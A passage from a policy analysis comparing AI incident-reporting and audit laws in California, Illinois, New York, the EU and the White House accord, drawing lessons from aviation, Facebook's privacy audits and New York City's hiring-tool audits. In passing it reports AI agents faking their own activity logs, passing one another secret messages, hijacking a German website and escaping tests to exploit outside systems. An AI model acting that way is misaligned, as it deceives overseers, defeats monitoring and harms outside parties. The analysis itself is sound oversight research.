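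The office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. In August 2026, Cal OES's list of official reports, *Reports to the Legislature*, showed nothing on AI incidents. The first annual summary, due in 2027, must anonymise and aggregate the reports and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summary may contain little information once these requirements are met.

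Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the state considered the Hugging Face attack to be below the reporting threshold. That conclusion may have been premature, because later in August METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to the statute's "deceptive techniques" than anything Anthropic found, although someone would still have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. There seems to be no public sign that the office has reconsidered. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack.

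Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no reports have arrived, outsiders cannot tell whether no incident has met the definition or developers have missed or withheld some that did. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it only when Reuters reported it months later.

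On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for stronger state rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. When the California governor's office announced its recommendations in November, it referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Under the emergency office's reading of the law, companies had to report few if any of these incidents.

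### What is harder to copy than a deadline

A drafter can copy a 72-hour deadline without knowing anything about AI, and a court can check whether a company met it. But the deadline is little evidence of whether the duty works. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. Under a rule that starts the clock at discovery, those seven months would not have counted toward the deadline. A developer that rarely checks its records will also have less to report than a careful one. The American laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but set no minimum standard for searching for them.

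Definitions are harder because they determine which warnings reach the office. California's covers mostly events that have already killed or injured someone. The late amendments to SB 53 show that this narrowness was a political choice. Lack of money does not explain it, since a wider definition would cost little to write. It would cost more to administer, however, because the office would need people who can tell a harmless test failure from an early sign of danger. Europe's experience with misdirected letters shows how quickly minor reports can take up a regulator's time.

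A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Gluck found the same requirements in New York's bill, and the Illinois General Assembly also adopted them. A GDPR notice must also cover the likely consequences and the steps the company is taking. The state laws allow a developer to send a correction later but don't require it. Anthropic's explanation changed substantially between July and September, so an office that kept only the first report would have drawn the wrong lesson. The EU code deals with this problem better because it calls for updates and a final report.

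Sharing incident reports requires several institutions to agree. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and the Illinois list is nearly the same. Neither list includes other developers, victims or foreign regulators. Yet Anthropic checked its tests because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an incident. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might still not know about its own incidents. New York's office has more freedom to share with other government bodies, and must consider factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk.

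Aviation in the United States has a fuller reporting system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a national system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, which can punish them. NASA's analysts remove names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days.

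The EU's rules on aviation incidents also contain a 72-hour deadline, but much of their value comes from what they require after a report. An airline must analyse any safety risk it identifies, take any corrective action needed, and normally send the authority its first results within 30 days and final results within three months. A shared European database lets authorities compare cases from different countries. Reportable events include those that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected. By that standard, a model entering a stranger's computer system during a test would clearly be reportable, even if it did no lasting damage.

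Some of this would be hard to transfer to AI. Aviation has thousands of operators, many flying the same aircraft, so analysts can remove a name and still publish a useful warning. A report about a frontier model may identify its developer even with the name removed. Protection from punishment is also easier to justify for a pilot who admits a mistake than for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A legislature could protect the employees who report and still hold the company responsible, as California's whistleblower rules partly do.

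## Copying audits and access for outside inspectors

An incident report contains only what the developer noticed and chose to describe, while a third-party audit lets someone outside the company look for problems. American legislators have included yearly audits in several frontier AI bills, but only Illinois has enacted such a requirement.

### The clause that California and New York dropped

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly audits starting in January 2026. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. Developers would have published a redacted report, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full one. The bill would also have forbidden auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything important.

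SB 53 revived the idea in a weaker form. The July 2025 version required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but only from 2030. Amendments that September removed the requirement. Besides the industry lobbying that Winshell describes, a shortage of auditors may have contributed, since the drafters had already delayed the requirement by more than four years. Saving public money is a less likely motive, because the developers would have paid for the audits.

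An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly audit, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The final act requires no audit, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* describes New York as requiring a single audit once a developer is large enough.

Representative Daniel Didech has repeatedly sponsored AI audit requirements in Illinois. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, introduced in February 2025, would have made developers hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every calendar year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Another of his bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of large frontier developers with rules on chatbots. Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House.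 Its audit clause drew opposition during the debate, PYMNTS reports, but stayed in the bill.

Some of the Illinois act's wording goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Both require the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to ensure compliance. But Illinois left out SB 1047's binding rules for auditors, its ban on misrepresentation and the Attorney General's right to see the full report.

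### How an Illinois audit works

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the Illinois General Assembly added some protections. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably meet that condition by hiring a few specialists. The auditor needs no licence, and no official has to approve its appointment.

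The Illinois act limits the audit to its section on safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the protection of whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could still examine some incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the developer must comply with its framework. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) both describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act.

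The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The act does not mention access to the models themselves or interviews with staff. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer "substantially complied", any important ways it deviated from the rules, and how it could improve. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,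 public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must explain the character of and reason for each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

The act gives Illinois officials access on request only to the audit report "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests. That clause would make more sense in a law that gave officials access to the full report, as SB 1047 did. The Attorney General could probably still get the full report during a lawsuit.

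Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but it releases a model in March and the biologists finish in April. An auditor who compares the dates will find the breach and report it, along with the developer's explanation. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow the framework, or up to $3 million if the developer has broken the act before. The bad report itself carries no penalty, and the developer does not have to carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the biologists had finished on time but used a weak test, the auditor might have had no breach to report, because the developer would still have had the model tested before release, as it promised.

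The public may have to wait for the first audit results because the act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired an auditor in December 2028 could argue that it had complied for that year, and the report might not appear until well into 2029.

### Inspection by the EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act lets officials inspect frontier developers instead of requiring yearly audits. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

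Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, but it must state its legal reason and set a deadline. If the documents do not settle whether the developer complied, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The evaluators, who may be officials or outside experts, can get access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Depending on the result, the Commission can have the model changed, restricted or withdrawn under Article 93.

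A developer that gives false information or refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

In the case of the late biologists, the AI Office could ask for the test records and, if they left doubts about compliance, have its own experts repeat the test. It might catch a weak test that an Illinois auditor would pass. But it doesn't have to inspect anyone. Illinois developers can expect an auditor every year, while a developer in Europe may go for years without an evaluation if the AI Office is short of staff or prefers to negotiate. The articles on general-purpose models also don't expressly give officials the right to enter a developer's offices or question its engineers. The Commission has had its powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how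 readily it will use them.

### The White House accord and the new Californian bills

The US federal government has asked for audits without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

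The accord is a year ahead of Illinois, and it covers companies that no state could easily have brought together. However, a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks a promise to the president but does not violate any statute. The accord probably cannot replace the Illinois audit, since Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the federal audits are at least as strict as its own.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Illinois, which requires audits, has no such register. Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open the register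 by 1 January 2029 and that only registered auditors may then conduct covered audits. Neither that article nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions a duty on frontier developers to be audited, and SB 53 contains none. California is therefore setting up a system for auditors without requiring frontier developers to use it.

AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further than any of these laws. It would put "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The bill would also require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before internal use and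 before release. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one.

Like New York's original bill, AB 1 defines a large developer by its spending instead of its revenue, with a threshold of $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill is still at an early stage, and California's legislature has previously removed an audit clause from another bill late in its passage.

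### Audit duties that became hollow

New York City has tried compulsory AI audits on a smaller scale. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps choose people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

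impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

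In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to job applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that outweigh every other criterion or can overrule a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Employers also have a reason to read the rules narrowly, since a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fines start at $500.

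The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, and three quarters of the calls were misdirected. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The law had an agency to enforce it, but that agency relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom knew that software had rejected them.

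Even when an audit takes place, it can miss a serious problem. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. A second settlement in 2019 gave the Commission the power to approve and remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

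The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a stronger audit duty. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 requires them to give auditors access to data and premises and to answer their questions. A firm cannot be the auditor if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it will not. It can remove confidential details from the public report, but it must send regulators the full version.

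In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, auditors found that several platforms had failed to meet particular duties. But the law's main requirement is to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, and there is no agreed way to measure this. The auditors therefore had to work partly with benchmarks and definitions that the platforms supplied. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt had warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a few auditors who depend on a few very large clients could be captured by them.

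The audits also do not seem to have led to the law's first big penalty. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for keeping a poor public record of its advertisements. It had opened the case two years earlier, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

### Four conditions for a real audit

The failures in New York and at Facebook suggest that an auditor needs a standard the client did not write, access to the things and people being examined, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the client. They also suggest that somebody with the power to act must read the result.

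The best evidence on how auditors' income affects their reports comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The law required the factories to hire and pay their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

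Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from ending the tie between auditor and client and how much came from the rechecks. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than judging an AI developer's risk management. But if auditors distort a number that anyone with the right instrument can check, they can more easily distort a finding like "substantially complied".

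The table applies the four conditions to the laws and proposals above.

| Law or proposal | Outside standard | Access to models or data, and staff | Auditor independent of the client | Reader with power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Mostly the developer's own framework | Necessary materials; models and staff not mentioned | Developer chooses and pays, with limits on financial ties | Attorney General, who gets a redacted report |
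| EU AI Act | The Act and its code of practice | Documents, models and source code; no express right to question staff | Yes, officials or experts they appoint | Commission, which can fine developers and withdraw models |
| White House accord | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | No legal right | Companies hire their own auditors | No statutory penalty |
| California's AB 1 (bill) | Some requirements set by law | Evaluators placed inside the developer | Yes, the state assigns them | Emergency office, which could issue orders |
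| New York City | A formula without a pass mark | Depends on the employer and the software's seller | Employer chooses and pays | City agency that found one violation in 32 companies |
| Digital Services Act | Legal duties, with benchmarks partly from the platforms | Data, premises and answers to questions | Platform chooses and pays, with limits on other work | Commission, which gets the full report |

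The Illinois act is weakest on the audit standard because it does not require the auditor to point out promises in the developer's framework that are too vague to check.

Access matters more for AI than for most audited businesses, because some of the evidence is in the behaviour of the models. An auditor who read only policies and summaries would probably not have discovered the activity logs that OpenAI's agents had faked. The Illinois phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" could be read to include logs, and perhaps a model, but a developer could dispute that reading, and the act provides no quick way to settle the disagreement.

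The Illinois ban on financial interests covers shareholdings and similar ties, but it is less clear whether it covers a firm that earns large fees for other work from the developer it audits. The Digital Services Act expressly addresses such fees, and AB 1 would avoid the problem by letting the state choose the evaluators. But after years in a company's building, state evaluators may come to see matters as the company does, or hope for a job there.

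### Objections from developers

A frontier model's weights are among the most valuable files a thief could steal, and each visitor with access creates another way to reach them. A detailed report on weak safeguards could also help attackers. Both risks are serious, but they mostly affect how an audit is done. An auditor can run tests on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the weights. Illinois already allows on-site reading and confidentiality rules. If anything, it allows too much restriction, because an auditor who may not take notes will struggle to support an unfavourable finding.

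Companies also fear that audits will expose their trade secrets and hurt them in court. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice, and that the findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. Exposing those gaps to regulators is much of the purpose of an audit, but a company that expects to be sued over what it writes may write less candidly. Cooley advises clients to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and a company could try to use privilege to keep its most worrying discussions from the auditor too. The Digital Services Act handles trade secrets better than Illinois does, because it removes them from the public version and gives regulators everything.

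The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. Even in the best current audits, auditors take much on trust, as Brundage and colleagues found, and demand is growing faster than experience. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws, arguing that the state would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

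Very few companies train models above the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year, so a handful of good teams could audit them all. Illinois also gave auditors almost eighteen months to prepare. A fixed date gives auditing firms a reason to hire and train people, which they would be unlikely to do if the duty might never take effect. But a deadline can't guarantee that the people they hire will be good at the work, and Illinois has no body to reject bad auditors. California might eventually use its register to do this within the state, but the register doesn't have to open until January 2029, a year after the Illinois duty takes effect.
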